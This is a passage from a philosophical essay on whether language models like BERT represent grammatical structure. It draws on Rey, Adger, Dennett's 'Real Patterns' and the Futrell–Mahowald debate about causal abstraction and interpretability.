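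To show that this is enough to explain something, Adger considers "Which woman did you wonder when left?", which English speakers find unacceptable. To understand it, a listener would have to connect "which woman" to the position before "left" by way of the edge of the embedded clause. In his analysis "when" already fills that edge, so the listener's grammar can't build the structure. The explanation refers to noun phrases and clauses, but it doesn't require the listener to represent them.

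If we apply Adger's view to a network, we ask what structure a state has instead of what it is about. That avoids the problem of the frog, because we no longer have to choose between several things the state might represent, but it doesn't avoid the problem of rival trees. Adger takes grammatical structures to be abstract descriptions of brain states, and he accepts that we don't yet know how the two correspond. With a network we can examine the states directly, but we still have to choose an alignment map, and different maps may yield different structures.

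Rey's view makes it easier to talk about mistakes. If BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb in a sentence where it is a noun, BERT is wrong. On Adger's view, BERT has built a structure containing a verb where English speakers build one containing a noun, which is an error only if BERT is supposed to match them. The training history may help settle whether it is, since BERT learned from text that English speakers wrote.

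Neither Rey nor Adger accepts the argument for indeterminacy. Rey thinks there is a fact about what a speaker represents, and Adger thinks there is a fact about the structure of the speaker's brain. On either view, the fact would still exist if grammars were tied, even though linguists would not know it.

### Two patterns in the same data

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) takes a position between realism and treating structure as a convenient way of talking. A pattern in data is real, according to Dennett, if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even after we record the exceptions. He imagines two observers who find different patterns in the same data. Each treats what doesn't fit as noise, and each can make money by betting on their own pattern. Dennett thinks both patterns can be real, with no further fact about which is the true one.

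Here is a small version with invented digits:

| | Digits | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 | |
| "10" repeated | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 3 |
| "110" repeated | 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 3 |

Both observers are right about nine of the twelve digits. They predict different fourteenth digits (0 for the first and 1 for the second), so they aren't using two notations for one pattern. Dennett was mainly interested in beliefs, and he thought two interpreters could attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person, predict different actions, and do equally well overall.

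We imagined this situation with C and C*, which each correctly predicted 700 of 1,000 edits. Dennett would accept that no fact makes either one the network's true tree, but he would still say that the network has structure, in the form of two overlapping patterns.

Two imperfect interpretations can tie because each captures part of a better one, so we should look for a third before deciding that nothing is left to find. In the example of the twelve digits, each observer's pattern has three exceptions. There are 220 ways to choose three digits out of twelve, so each observer needs about 8 bits to record which digits their pattern gets wrong. But for every digit, at least one of the two patterns is right. A third observer who notices this needs only 6 bits to record which pattern is right at each of the six places where they disagree. In a long enough series, this would save more bits than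 it takes to state both patterns.

Futrell and Mahowald apply Dennett's idea to language models. They expect the mechanisms behind something like subject-verb agreement to be messy and to match categories like "subject" only roughly. But they think a theory without subjects would be like the physics of Dennett's imaginary aliens, who can predict where every atom in a person will go without realizing that the person wants coffee. The theory might be accurate, but it would be hopelessly complicated and would miss what different cases have in common.

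They also use real patterns to explain why language models work. To predict text well, a model has to find a compressed description of it, and linguistic structure helps make that compression possible. They borrow a comparison from Stephen Wolfram. The decimal expansion of 3227/555 is 5.8144144144..., with 144 repeating forever, so we can work out that the millionth decimal place is a 4 without calculating the others. If the digits had no pattern, we would have no such shortcut.

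Their article appeared with commentaries in 2026. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Nefdt and Ladyman ask in one of these whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and whether the article has Dennett's idea slightly backwards. The standard illustration of that idea is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, and complicated shapes emerge and move across it. The simple rules are at the bottom level there, whereas Futrell and Mahowald put the messy details at the bottom and the tidy theory on top.

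Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. You presumably believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, even if you have never thought about it, and there may be nothing in your head that consistently corresponds to this belief. The belief still helps predict what you will say. In their view, grammatical structure may be real in the same way, without matching any single mechanism.

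This answers the point about the Game of Life better than it answers the question of where the patterns are. English text contains subject-verb agreement, so any model that imitates English well will show that pattern in its output, whatever it does internally. To find out whether a pattern belongs to the network's states, we have to look for it in the effects of changing those states, and those effects may favor a different tree than the output does.

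In his commentary *Keeping it real*, Millière is sympathetic to Futrell and Mahowald but argues that they understate what researchers can discover. He thinks language models implement specific algorithms for linguistic tasks, and that causal abstraction lets us test rigorously whether these are the algorithms linguists have proposed. If he is right, we may often be able to replace a vague claim about patterns with a precise claim about the steps a network takes.

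Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for such tests but expect less clear-cut answers. They note that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there, and they suspect we may have to get used to "shades of gray". The evidence so far fits their expectation better. In the study of fillers and gaps, which Mahowald coauthored, a direction learned from one construction often worked on others, but relative clauses transferred poorly and animacy affected the results. One shared algorithm explains much but not all of these results, and nobody has shown that a different algorithm couldn't explain as much.
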